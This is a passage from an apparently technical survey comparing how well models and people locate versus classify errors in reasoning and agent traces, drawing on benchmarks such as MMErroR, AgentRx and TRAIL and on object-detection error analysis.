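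GPT-5 wrote the faulty chains. It received the picture, the question, the correct answer and definitions of the four error types: visual perception, reasoning, question comprehension and knowledge deployment (using a wrong fact or formula). It then picked a type that could lead to a believable wrong answer and wrote a confident solution containing only that error.

The error types are easier to separate under the definitions in GPT-5's instructions than under ErrorRadar's. After a visual error, the rest of the reasoning should mostly make sense given that misreading. In a chain with a reasoning error, everything taken from the picture must be correct. These definitions would settle the bar chart dispute, because a chain that gives the wrong height for a bar contains a visual error, while one that gives the right heights but picks the wrong bar contains a reasoning error. Arithmetic slips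 count as reasoning errors, which removes the boundary between calculation and reasoning that caused much of the confusion in ErrorRadar.

Twenty experts (six professors and fourteen doctoral students) then checked each chain in three rounds, with a different expert each round. They discarded a chain if it was incoherent or irrelevant, if GPT-5 had given it the wrong type, or if the error could plausibly belong to more than one type. Finally, at least two linguistics experts rated the remaining chains for coherence, clarity, consistency and how easy the error was to locate, and Shi and colleagues removed those with low ratings.

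| Stage | Chains left | Removed at this stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 10,000 | – |
| First expert | 3,929 | 60.7 |
| Second expert | 3,239 | 17.6 |
| Third expert | 3,148 | 2.8 |
| Quality ratings | 1,997 | 36.6 |

Only a fifth of the chains were kept, but the errors in the rest were not necessarily all ambiguous. The last filtering step was based on quality, and Shi and colleagues do not say how many chains the experts discarded for each reason.

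Shi and colleagues describe the third round as showing 97.19% agreement, but this is the share of chains that a third expert approved after two others had approved them. That is a much easier test than having experts choose a type independently. The next two experts approved 80% of the chains that the first approved. A separate pilot on 300 cases gave a kappa of 0.796, which probably measures agreement on error types, although Shi and colleagues describe it only as a measure of their annotation standards.

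Human experts scored between 76.2% and 89.5% on the finished benchmark. The best of the 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 66.65%, followed by Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 64.8% and GPT-5.2 at 64.3%. Knowledge errors make up 44% of the cases, so three of the models would have scored higher by always answering "knowledge error". On a scale where that strategy scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, Gemini scores 0.40 and the experts score between 0.57 and 0.81.

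The best model was therefore 10 to 23 points behind people on cases that several experts had found clear. Loose definitions alone cannot easily explain a gap this large. The comparison's main weakness is that Shi and colleagues do not explain how they tested the human experts, or whether the low and high scores belong to individuals or groups. If the experts had worked with the four definitions before, they would have had an advantage.

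In a small experiment on 200 cases, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 66.5% to 68.5% and LLaMA-4-Maverick's, a weaker open model, from 39.5% to 47.0%. The weaker model seems to have learned something about how to use the labels. Gemini gained only four cases, so unfamiliar labels probably account for little of its gap, though four examples may be too few to convey all the boundaries between the labels.

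Models also did worse when they could answer that the chain contained no error. Gemini's score fell to 61.4% and Qwen-VL-Max's from 58.2% to 40.0%. As in EIC-Math, some of the failures to identify the error type came from accepting a faulty solution as correct.

### Why the human scores differ so much

Human experts scored far higher on MMErroR than on ErrorRadar (60.7%). Removing ambiguous cases probably helped, but the benchmarks differ in other ways that would also raise the MMErroR score.

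One is the source of the errors. GPT-5 had a type in mind when it wrote each chain, and the experts checked that the text fitted it. ErrorRadar's annotators had to infer a cause from an answer. Another is the list of categories. If ErrorRadar treated calculation and reasoning errors as one category, as MMErroR does, GPT-4o's category accuracy would rise from 53.1% to at least 65%, without any change in how well it understood the mistakes. (A verifier that always chose the merged category would score 74.5%, so the higher figure would not be more impressive.)

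The way MMErroR was built also partly explains its high human scores. If experts remove the cases they disagree on, other experts with similar training will tend to agree on the rest. The benchmark therefore shows that people can classify many errors reliably, but not how reliably they would classify errors that occur in practice.

MMErroR also cannot show whether its errors are easier to locate than to classify, because its main test does not include finding the wrong step. Shi and colleagues use the step only in a separate experiment, where they give it as a hint. One of the quality ratings was for how easy an error was to locate, so the filter probably made the errors easier to locate as well.

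### Agreement on agent traces

The agreement that Barke and colleagues report for AgentRx is much higher than the estimates for ErrorRadar. Three annotators independently labelled 30 traces from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and the reported mean is 0.89. If the nine categories were as common in this sample as in the full benchmark, a kappa of 0.9 would mean that a pair disagreed on two or three of the 30 traces.

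This figure is best read as agreement on the category. Barke and colleagues link it to both the step and the category in their introduction, but their detailed account uses it to show that the categories are well defined, and they give no separate figure for the step. People can agree on the category and still disagree on the step, since an agent can fail several times in the same way.

Agreement is probably high partly because a trace contains more evidence about the causes of errors than a student's answer does. Barke and colleagues turned each category into a short list of yes-or-no questions, many of which an annotator can answer from the trace. For example, an invalid tool call requires an error message about the form of the request, and a system failure requires a sign such as a timeout or an unreachable server, so the annotator doesn't have to infer what the agent was thinking in either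 case.

Some cases are still debatable. In one Flash run, the plan required an agent to provide a link to a home page, but the agent made up a different link. The annotators labelled this "invention of new information", but the agent had also failed to follow the plan, which is another category on the list.

The annotators' shared experience probably raised agreement too. Three annotators developed the categories by reading traces from the same three settings, comparing notes and merging similar descriptions. If the same people took part in the agreement test, as seems likely, they already shared an understanding of borderline cases. Newcomers with only the written definitions might agree less. The RelWork traces, which the annotators labelled after fixing the definitions, would have been a harder test, but the sample of 30 included none of them.

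Deshpande and colleagues measured the consistency of TRAIL's annotations differently, by having reviewers check 63 annotated traces. The reviewers changed 5.63% of the 444 spans from SWE-bench and 5.31% of the 697 spans from GAIA. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but these rates are not comparable with kappa. Reviewers who start from existing labels may accept some that they would not have chosen themselves. Also, only 29% of spans in the whole benchmark contain an error, and leaving an error-free span unchanged counts as agreement. If the reviewed traces had a similar share of spans with errors, and all the changes were to those spans, the reviewers would have changed nearly a fifth of the spans with errors.

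The TRAIL figures combine location and category, because a reviewer could change a span by adding an error, removing one or relabelling one. The revisions most often involved repeated tool calls that waste resources, invented statements and, in GAIA, searches for irrelevant information. Identifying these errors requires a judgement about degree or evidence, such as how many repeated calls are too many.

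In long traces, people can agree less on where an error is than on what kind it is. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Chance agreement is close to zero with so many steps, so kappa would also be about 0.4. This is similar to the lower estimate for categories in ErrorRadar and far below the agreement on categories in AgentRx. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and annotators differ.

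Translation researchers face the same problem when they assess translations. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme, an annotator highlights the faulty words, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates the error's severity. Two annotators may highlight different words for the same error, or one may mark an error that the other considers acceptable. Researchers then have to decide how much the highlighted words must overlap to count as the same location, and they can compare categories only for errors that both annotators marked. Annotators could therefore agree closely on categories while often disagreeing about which words are wrong. A single agreement figure for an agent benchmark can also hide a difference between agreement on location and agreement on category.

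### People who locate an error and then classify it

A more direct test is to plant an error of known location and type, then ask people to identify both. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) uses this test in a study of how the format of a model's reasoning affects the people who check it. The study recruited participants through announcements in university classes, and 50 people completed it in time.

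GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, writing its reasoning traces in six formats. The researchers then inserted one error into each of 42 correct traces and checked the results by hand. Each error was either an incorrect calculation or an incorrect premise, meaning a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step.

For the error task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an inserted error and some without. They could choose a step, say that there was no error or say that they could not tell. Those who chose a step then picked the type of error from six options. Lim and colleagues counted two of these, "incorrect assumption" and "incorrect fact, rule, or formula", as an incorrect premise, which leaves five distinct answers: calculation, premise, missing step, irrelevant reasoning and other.

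The table gives the results for the faulty traces in which participants chose a step. The last column covers only the participants who chose the right step.

| Format | Right step | Right type |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 | 6 of 15 |
| Step by step | 21 of 22 | 10 of 21 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 30 of 41 | 14 of 30 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 | 0 of 12 |
| Series of subproblems | 19 of 21 | 11 of 19 |
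| Reusable template | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 |
| Total | 109 of 153 | 43 of 109 |

When participants saw an error and could place it, they found the right step in 71% of cases. Where they had found the right step, they chose the right error type only 39% of the time. The type score was lower than the step score in every format. Across all 173 faulty traces, including those where participants saw no error or could not place it, they found the right step in 63% and got both the step and the type right in 25%.

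Guessing does not explain the difference. The traces have about four steps on average, so a random guess would find the error roughly 26% of the time and pick the right type, out of five, 20% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 0.61 for the step and 0.24 for the type. Lim and colleagues' scoring should also have favoured the type, because people who have found an error are better placed to classify it.

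The design made errors easier to locate in another way, though, because participants saw the same problem six times and some versions were correct. Someone who noticed that two versions gave different numbers could compare them and find the faulty step without understanding the problem well. The comparison would help less in deciding whether the error was a bad premise or a bad calculation. Because each participant saw several traces, the 153 answers are not independent. Some formats also have very few cases.

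The labels may also explain much of the low type score. The survey form offers short descriptions without definitions, and three of the five distinct answers were never correct. If step 2 of the notebook solution had said that the discount was 20% of 60, which is 12, the study would define the error as an incorrect premise, because the problem gives a discount of 30%. But a participant could reasonably call it an incorrect calculation, since the solver calculated the wrong discount, and would lose the point despite knowing exactly what was wrong. Asking participants to explain the error in their own words before choosing a label would have shown how often this happened.

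## Experiments on why the two tasks differ

Most of Lim and colleagues' participants found the faulty step, but fewer than half of those who did chose the right type of error. Loose labels probably explain part of this, but a verifier might also locate an error and then misclassify it for at least three other reasons. Researchers can test these by giving a model either the faulty step or the error type and measuring how accurately it identifies the other.

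### Three explanations

The *cause explanation*, which is close to what Yan and colleagues proposed, is that a verifier only has to detect a contradiction to locate an error, but must identify what caused the contradiction to classify the error. In the notebook problem, the line 60 + 18 = 78 must be wrong because a discount cannot raise the price, but that does not show why the solver wrote it. If this explanation is right, a model that is given the location of the error should still often choose the wrong category.

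According to the *inheritance explanation*, a verifier first picks a step and then classifies the error in that step. If it picks step 5 of the original notebook solution, it has to assign an error category to a correct division. If this explanation is right, category accuracy should rise sharply when the verifier is told which step contains the error, and a verifier that picks the wrong step should rarely get the category right.

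The *separate-evidence explanation* is that the two tasks use partly different information, so either can be done first. A reader who sees only that two people paid $41 each for $60 of notebooks might guess that the solver added the discount instead of subtracting it, and then look for the line where that happened. If this explanation is right, giving a model the category should help it find the step.

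These explanations are compatible, so the experiments are more useful for judging how much each contributes than for choosing one.

### Supplying the type of error

In EIC-Math, Li and colleagues repeated the step task with the error type included in the prompt. They report that this raised step accuracy by an average of 45.9%, and correction accuracy by 47.9%. These are relative gains, and the gains in percentage points are much smaller. The table gives the results on GSM8K without worked examples.

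| Model | Reported an error, no hint (%) | Step accuracy, no hint (%) | Step accuracy, type given (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 91.4 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.8 | 14.7 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.1 | 35.9 | 56.7 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The average rises from 36.3% to 44.9%, a gain of 8.6 points, or 24% in relative terms. On MathQA, it rises from 31.0% to 36.4%. The published 45.9% is probably the average of each model's relative gain over both datasets and both prompt styles, which is about 49% when calculated from the rounded scores. That average depends heavily on one comparison, in which LLaMA-2-13B's step accuracy rises from 0.3% to 1.7%, a relative gain of 467%. Without it, the average would be about 31%. Average correction accuracy rises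 by roughly 10 to 17 points, depending on the dataset and prompt.

The hint also reveals that the solution contains an error, which the model otherwise has to determine. Apart from LLaMA-2-13B, the models that had accepted the most faulty solutions gained the most. Gemini Pro's correction accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.7% to 84.4%, probably in large part because it stopped accepting wrong solutions. Even GPT-4's gain of 3.5 points could come entirely from the 5.4% of solutions in which it had reported no error.

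Models can benefit from being told that an answer is wrong, even without being told what the error is. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models only whether their previous answers were correct. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when the models reviewed their answers without this information. Much of that gain came from leaving correct answers alone, which is impossible in EIC-Math's step task because every solution is faulty. Still, EIC-Math could have usefully included a control prompt that told models a solution had an error but not which type. Without that control, it gives only weak support to the separate-evidence explanation.

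Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison using 200 cases from MMErroR. They measured how often models answered the original question correctly under four conditions: with the question alone, with the faulty reasoning added, with the faulty reasoning and the wrong step identified, and with the faulty reasoning and the error type identified. The last two conditions both reveal that an error exists.

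| Model | Question alone (%) | Faulty reasoning added (%) | Gain from also revealing the step (points) | Gain from also revealing the type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.0 | 82.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 80.5 | 81.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 78.5 | 80.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 73.0 | 74.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

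Knowing the type helped every model more than knowing the step did, by 11 to 15 cases for the three strongest models but only four for Qwen and two for LLaMA. The type therefore seems to contain useful information that the step does not, as both the cause and separate-evidence explanations predict.

An error's type can identify what a model was missing. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, classified models' errors and then added verified information to the prompts. When given chemical knowledge, one model corrected 70.0% of knowledge-gap errors, up from 16.7%, and another corrected 65.6%, up from 13.3%. This knowledge had no significant effect on other types of error. In MMErroR, the label "visual perception error" might similarly prompt a model to look at the picture again, which would help even if it never found the faulty step.

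But how much a hint helps doesn't measure how hard it would be to work out. The step hint may have helped little in MMErroR because the models could already find the step, or because they solved the problem from scratch and mostly ignored the faulty reasoning. The second explanation is plausible, since adding the faulty reasoning changed their accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

The benefit would also shrink if models had to predict the error type themselves. In *Why, Where, How* (2026), a study of errors in database queries written from ordinary-language questions, the model Opus 4.8 predicted the annotated type for only about half of the queries with a single error.

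If classifying an error takes deeper understanding than locating it, classification should also depend more on being able to solve the problem. The evidence for this is weak. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 87.0% of a sample of questions whose error it had classified correctly, and 71.5% of a sample whose error it had misclassified. The correlation was about 0.19, the highest of the five models they tested. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reports correlations below 0.2 between locating an error and solving the problem. The two studies used different models and problems.

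### Supplying the location

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) did the opposite of the EIC-Math experiment by giving models the location of a mistake. The models had struggled to find mistakes even in objective, unambiguous cases. When they received the true location and could return to that point in their reasoning, they performed better across five tasks. Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can fix their mistakes but correct themselves poorly because they cannot find them.

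GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern with medical notes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), it wrote better corrections when the researchers identified the sentence containing the error than when it had to find that sentence itself.

These results show that finding an error can be the hardest part of correcting it, and that a model can often fix an error without being told its category. They do not show whether locating errors is harder than classifying them, because neither study tested classification. A model might also work out the cause once it is given the error's location.

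Knowing the error's location may have helped more in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues than in MMErroR because the models in those experiments could restart from the mistake, whereas in MMErroR the whole faulty solution stayed in the prompt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that revisions were more accurate when they continued from reasoning that was still free of errors. It also reports that dividing reasoning into explicit steps reduced the failure rate for locating errors from 26.9% to 0.8%. Part of the difficulty of locating errors therefore comes from how the model has to indicate a place, as with the span identifiers in TRAIL.

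The most direct test of the inheritance explanation would measure category accuracy twice, once with the step the model chose and once with the true step. *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of software that finds, locates and explains security flaws in stages, explains the logic of such tests. If a later stage improves when given correct evidence but not when given the earlier stage's predictions, the model can evidently use good evidence, and the problem lies in the predictions or in how the system passes them on. Nobody seems to have run the direct test on reasoning traces, but a few experiments come close.

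In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), models received a problem and the solution up to a given step, then had to say what type of error that step contained, if any. They often confused mathematical errors with logical inconsistencies, and the researchers merged the two types because they found the boundary between them so thin. Classification remained difficult even when the models knew which step to judge, which is evidence against inheritance as the whole explanation. The experiment does not show whether the models misunderstood the causes of the errors or whether the labels were too similar.

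A test on videos of people following instructions gives some support to the idea that classification inherits errors from earlier stages. The system in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) identifies the step a person is performing, finds when it happens, and then classifies how well the person carried it out. Its macro-averaged F1 for classification was 66.6% overall and 73.3% when the earlier stages were correct. For slips, one of the hardest classes, F1 rose from 37.5% to 54.5%.

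When the earlier stages were correct, the shortfall from a perfect score was about a fifth smaller. Even this may overstate how much of the shortfall comes from earlier errors. The researchers selected cases in which the earlier stages had succeeded instead of supplying the right answers, and actions that are easy to find may also be easy to classify.

### Choosing the step first

Barke and colleagues tested the order of the two judgements directly. GPT-5 either returned the critical step and the category together, or chose the step first and then classified it. These are the scores without the log of failed checks that AgentRx can supply:

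| Setting | Step accuracy, together (%) | Step accuracy, step first (%) | Category accuracy, together (%) | Category accuracy, step first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 80.2 | 76.2 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| RelWork | 51.9 | 52.6 | 46.7 | 48.1 |
| Magentic-One | 32.6 | 23.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| τ-bench | 29.9 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 32.5 |

On Magentic-One, when GPT-5 chose the step first, it got about four fewer steps right in 44 runs and about one more category right. If mistakes in locating errors simply carried over to classifying them, the category score should have fallen too.

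Barke and colleagues say that choosing the step first can reduce step accuracy. The more likely reason is that considering the category helps the judge choose the step. If a run seems to have failed because an agent invented a file, for instance, the judge can look for the point where the file first appears. This would favour the separate-evidence explanation. Barke and colleagues instead suggest that the category then depends on an unreliable step, but that would lower category accuracy, since the judge has already chosen the step by then.

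The same trade-off appeared in other settings when the judge was also given a model's step-by-step log of failed checks. Choosing the step first lowered step accuracy by 4 to 7 points in τ-bench, Flash and RelWork and left it unchanged in Magentic-One. Category accuracy fell by 6 points in RelWork but rose by 3 to 6 points in the other three settings. Each difference amounts to only a few runs, so the direction is more informative than the size.

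Inheritance could still contribute, because a step near the annotated one may be enough to classify the failure. Without the log, GPT-5's chosen step on Magentic-One was on average 22.5 steps from the annotated one when it answered both questions together, and 16.9 when it chose the step first. Choosing the step first gave fewer exact matches, but the smaller average distance might have helped GPT-5 recognise the right kind of failure.

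One Magentic-One run shows how a wrong location can lead to a wrong category. The coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that assumption, an error the annotators labelled "invention of new information". AgentRx's checks focused on step 51, where a safety filter blocked a later action. The resulting diagnosis was "guardrails triggered", although the block had not caused the run to fail.

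Locating an error before classifying it can also help when the possible types depend on the location. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) examines systems that look up documents before answering. A model that classified errors stage by stage agreed with human annotators on the stage in 57.8% of cases and on the type in 40.3%. When it had to choose from all 16 types at once, the figures were 41.1% and 31.1%.

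If a matching type always implies a matching stage, the stage-by-stage method got the type right in about 70% of the cases where it had the right stage, compared with 76% for the single prompt. Its advantage on types therefore came from finding the stage more often. Type accuracy inherited this gain in stage accuracy, partly because of how the categories are designed. When each type belongs to a single stage, a wrong stage rules out the right type, whereas a calculation error can occur at almost any step of a mathematical solution.

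### Errors that become visible later

A contradiction may appear several steps after the mistake, which complicates the cause explanation's claim that locating is easier because a contradiction is enough to reveal an error. If step 2 of the notebook solution had read, "The club pays 30% of 60, which is 18," the arithmetic would be correct, and the later steps would follow from it to a final share of $11. A verifier might not detect a problem until that final answer, which is suspiciously low.

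Srivatsa and colleagues tested models on 1,002 incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, each annotated with its first-error step and one of seven error types. To measure how early or late a prediction was, they subtracted the actual step from the predicted one and divided by the length of the solution. Models flagged misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, and missing or extra variables slightly too early. Their predictions for calculation and unit-conversion errors were not consistently early or late. The type of an error therefore affects how hard it is to locate, and knowing that a student misunderstood the question would be a reason to look for the error before the step the model flagged.

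Making the contradiction easier to see improves step accuracy. Srivatsa and colleagues gave models either a reference solution or a corrected version of the student's solution. The model wrote the corrected version from the reference, keeping the student's method. PRM800K, the second dataset in the table, has harder problems and longer solutions.

| Model and dataset | No solution (%) | Reference solution (%) | Corrected student solution (%) |
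|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school problems | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o, PRM800K | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B, grade-school problems | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama3-70B, PRM800K | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, grade-school problems | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

The results for GPT-4o and Llama fit the idea that locating an error depends on spotting a mismatch, since a corrected solution that follows the student's steps makes the first difference easier to see. Qwen's drop to roughly chance level also fits this idea. Its "corrections" often left the original mistake in place and changed later steps to reach the right answer, so comparing the two versions pointed to the wrong step.

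Some errors require more than spotting a mismatch. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. Let $I_i$ be 1 if step $i$ follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and let $O_i$ be 1 if it provides a valid basis for the next step. A verifier that only looks backwards stops at $\tau_{\text{seq}}$, while one that checks both directions stops at $\tau_{\text{exp}}$:

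$$\tau_{\text{seq}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{exp}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \text{ or } O_i = 0\}$$

The two-way check never stops later than the backward one, because it has an extra reason to stop. But even the step where it stops may only reveal an earlier mistake. PRO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, therefore lists up to five possible sources of the inconsistency. It repairs each in turn, checks whether the inconsistency disappears, and uses the results to choose the most likely source.

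On an arithmetic task with adjustable length, PRO scored 98.4% on the shortest problems, and a method that only checks forwards through the solution scored 99.4%. On the longest problems, PRO scored 56.5% and the forward-only method 46.6%. PRO's lead was smaller on faulty solutions to GSM8K problems, at 0 to 6 points across four models. On medical reasoning it was 8 to 15 points, but PRO also wrongly rejected more correct solutions, so some of that gain may come from reporting errors more often.

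These results limit how far the cause explanation applies. A verifier may be able to locate an error that shows up immediately just by noticing a contradiction. When the contradiction appears later, the verifier has to work out what caused it to find the right step, so locating the error loses much of the advantage over classifying it that the cause explanation predicts.

Later steps can also distract a verifier. Li and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested detected and corrected errors better when the solution stopped at the faulty step than when it continued to a final answer.

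### Finding the right sentence and misjudging it

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested whether models that point to the right place also understand what is wrong there. They used pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence. In one pair, the faulty note names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*. Each of 15 models assessed the notes separately, citing evidence and classifying each note as faulty or correct.

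Thirteen of the models gave the right verdict on both notes in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from random answers on balanced data. The most common failure was to call both notes wrong. On one English dataset, when models failed this way, they still cited the faulty sentence in 69% of the faulty notes on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38% of these failed pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes.

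Zhang and Beheshti call this a gap between localization and judgement. It resembles the gap the cause explanation predicts, but the models had to decide whether an error existed, not name its type.

However, citing the right sentence may not mean that a model has located an error. A model that cites the diagnosis in both notes could have learned only that clinical errors tend to be in diagnoses. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that prominent medical terms may account for some of the matches. Step accuracy on mathematical solutions could have the same weakness, since a benchmark with only faulty solutions cannot show whether a model would flag the same step in a correct solution.

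### Using error types to check reasoning

If knowing an error's type helps a verifier find it, a verifier that checks for error types should judge steps better. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) tests this with PathFinder-PRM, a process reward model that checks each step for particular types of error before judging whether the step is correct. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 69.5, versus 67.0 for a version without separate error categories. The gain was under 2 points on GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, and over 3 points on the two harder sets.

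This favours the separate-evidence explanation, because judging error types first improved the judgements about steps. But the improvement is modest, and PathFinder-PRM checks for error types one step at a time, so it never has to classify the error in a whole solution before locating it.

Error types can also help a model check its own work while it solves a problem. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) sorted the mistakes in 583 failed solutions by Llama-3.3-70B into 21 classes. It turned the common classes into five questions for the model to consider at each step, such as whether it had used every condition in the problem. The table gives the average number of wrong answers on 4,300 problems.

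| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,111 | 692 | 2,058 |
| "Pay particular attention" | 1,105 | 596 | 2,068 |
| Two broad error categories | 1,102 | 474 | 2,067 |
| Questions based on detailed classes | 1,079 | 443 | 2,022 |

The detailed questions worked best for all three models, but they prevented fewer than 40 mistakes for Llama and Gemma. Qwen gained much more, though most of its gain also appeared with just the two broad categories. The result is indirect evidence about locating and classifying errors, because the models had no faulty solution to diagnose. It suggests that information about which mistakes are common can help a model avoid some of them, even without information about where they would occur.

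## The comparison with object detection and attribute recognition

Yan and colleagues support their explanation by comparison with object detection, where they say locating an object is "relatively simpler" than classifying it, citing two surveys. But vision researchers have found that errors in either task can reduce a detector's accuracy more. Which one does depends mainly on how precisely the detector has to locate the object and how similar the classes are.

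The first survey is *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Yan and colleagues cite its 2023 version, which does not contain the claim. Zou and colleagues list accurate localisation among the field's main challenges and review several ways to improve it. They also note that YOLO, an influential fast detector, located objects less accurately than slower systems did, especially small objects. The abstract of the second survey, *New Generation Deep Learning for Video Object Detection* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), does not compare the difficulty of the two tasks.

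The original 2019 version of the first survey comes closer to a comparison. Zou, Shi and colleagues explain that classification needs features that stay the same when an object moves, while localisation needs features that change with it. If a dog moves ten pixels to the left, its position changes but its category doesn't. The deeper layers of a neural network tend to be better for recognising the object, and the shallower ones, which keep more information about edges and contours, tend to be better for locating it. We can't tell from this difference which task is easier.

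### How a detector is scored

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds, names the object's class and gives a confidence score. To decide whether the box is in the right place, researchers compute its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the box that the annotators drew:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one of them}}$$

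Suppose a dog fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detector's box is also 20 pixels too low, they share 6,400 pixels and cover 13,600, and the IoU falls to 0.47. Under the common threshold of 0.5, only the first box counts as correctly located.

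The class must also be right. If the detector labels the first box "cat", that box is a false cat detection, and the dog is missed unless another box correctly labels and locates it.

The usual summary score also takes confidence into account. For each class, researchers rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident. At each position in the list, they calculate precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its mean over all classes is called mAP.

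For example, suppose an image contains two dogs and the detector returns three dog boxes, ranked by confidence, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 after the first box, which finds one dog, and 2/3 after the third, which finds the other, so the average precision is 0.83. If the wrong box had had the lowest confidence, the average precision would have been 1.

mAP therefore resembles joint accuracy more than step accuracy, because a detection counts only if the place and the class are both right. COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 classes of everyday objects, averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. To find out whether localisation or classification is the weaker part, researchers have to take the score apart.

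### What detectors get wrong

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, classified the false detections of two detectors that predate modern deep learning. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. For each class, they took as many of the detector's most confident detections as there were real objects of that class and examined the false ones. They counted a detection as a localisation error if it overlapped an object of the right class too little (an IoU of 0.1 to 0.5) or duplicated another detection of the same object. The table gives the share of false detections caused by poor localisation and by confusion with a similar class, such as a cow with a horse.

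| Objects | FGMR detector, localisation (%) | FGMR detector, similar class (%) | VGVZ detector, localisation (%) | VGVZ detector, similar class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17 | 51 | 22 | 63 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Furniture | 19 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
| People | 56 | 10 | 50 | 11 |

Most of the detectors' mistakes on animals were about the kind of animal, whereas their mistakes on people were mostly about position. The remaining false detections were confusions with dissimilar objects or with the background. Confusion with similar classes was most common for cows, where it caused 66% to 71% of false detections. The obvious explanation is that the dataset contains several four-legged animals that look alike but nothing that looks much like a person. Calculation and reasoning errors in ErrorRadar may be hard to separate for a similar reason.

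The figures for animals probably exaggerate the role of classification. Hoiem and colleagues counted an error as class confusion whenever the box overlapped an object of a similar class by at least 0.1, even if the box was also misplaced.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, separated these cases. They sorted a detector's mistakes into six types:

- the right place but the wrong class
- the right class but a poor location
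- both wrong
- a second detection of the same object
- a detection where there is only background
- a missed object that none of the other types explains

They then corrected all the mistakes of one type, left the others alone and measured how much the score rose. They measured each type from the original score because the order of correction would otherwise affect the result. Removing false detections raises precision more when few others remain, so the type corrected last would look more important than it is.

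The results below are for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on COCO. The last two columns show how many points the detector would gain if every mistake of that type were corrected.

| IoU threshold | Score | Gain from correcting classes | Gain from correcting locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 57.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| 0.8 | 36.1 | 1.3 | 31.6 |
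| 0.9 | 12.0 | 0.2 | 55.1 |

Localisation errors lower Mask R-CNN's score about twice as much as classification errors at the most lenient threshold, and far more at the strictest. This is the opposite of what Yan and colleagues say about object detection. The detector's output is the same in every row, so the change comes entirely from the scoring rule. The effect of class errors shrinks as the threshold rises, partly because a mislabelled box must be well placed to count as a pure class error, and fewer boxes meet the stricter threshold.

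The order reverses on LVIS, which uses the same images as COCO but labels more than 1,200 classes, most of them rare. Bolya and colleagues found that classification errors dominate on this dataset. They first reported that missed objects were the main problem, because their software ignored some mislabelled detections. After they fixed this, almost all the loss they had attributed to missed objects turned out to come from misclassification.

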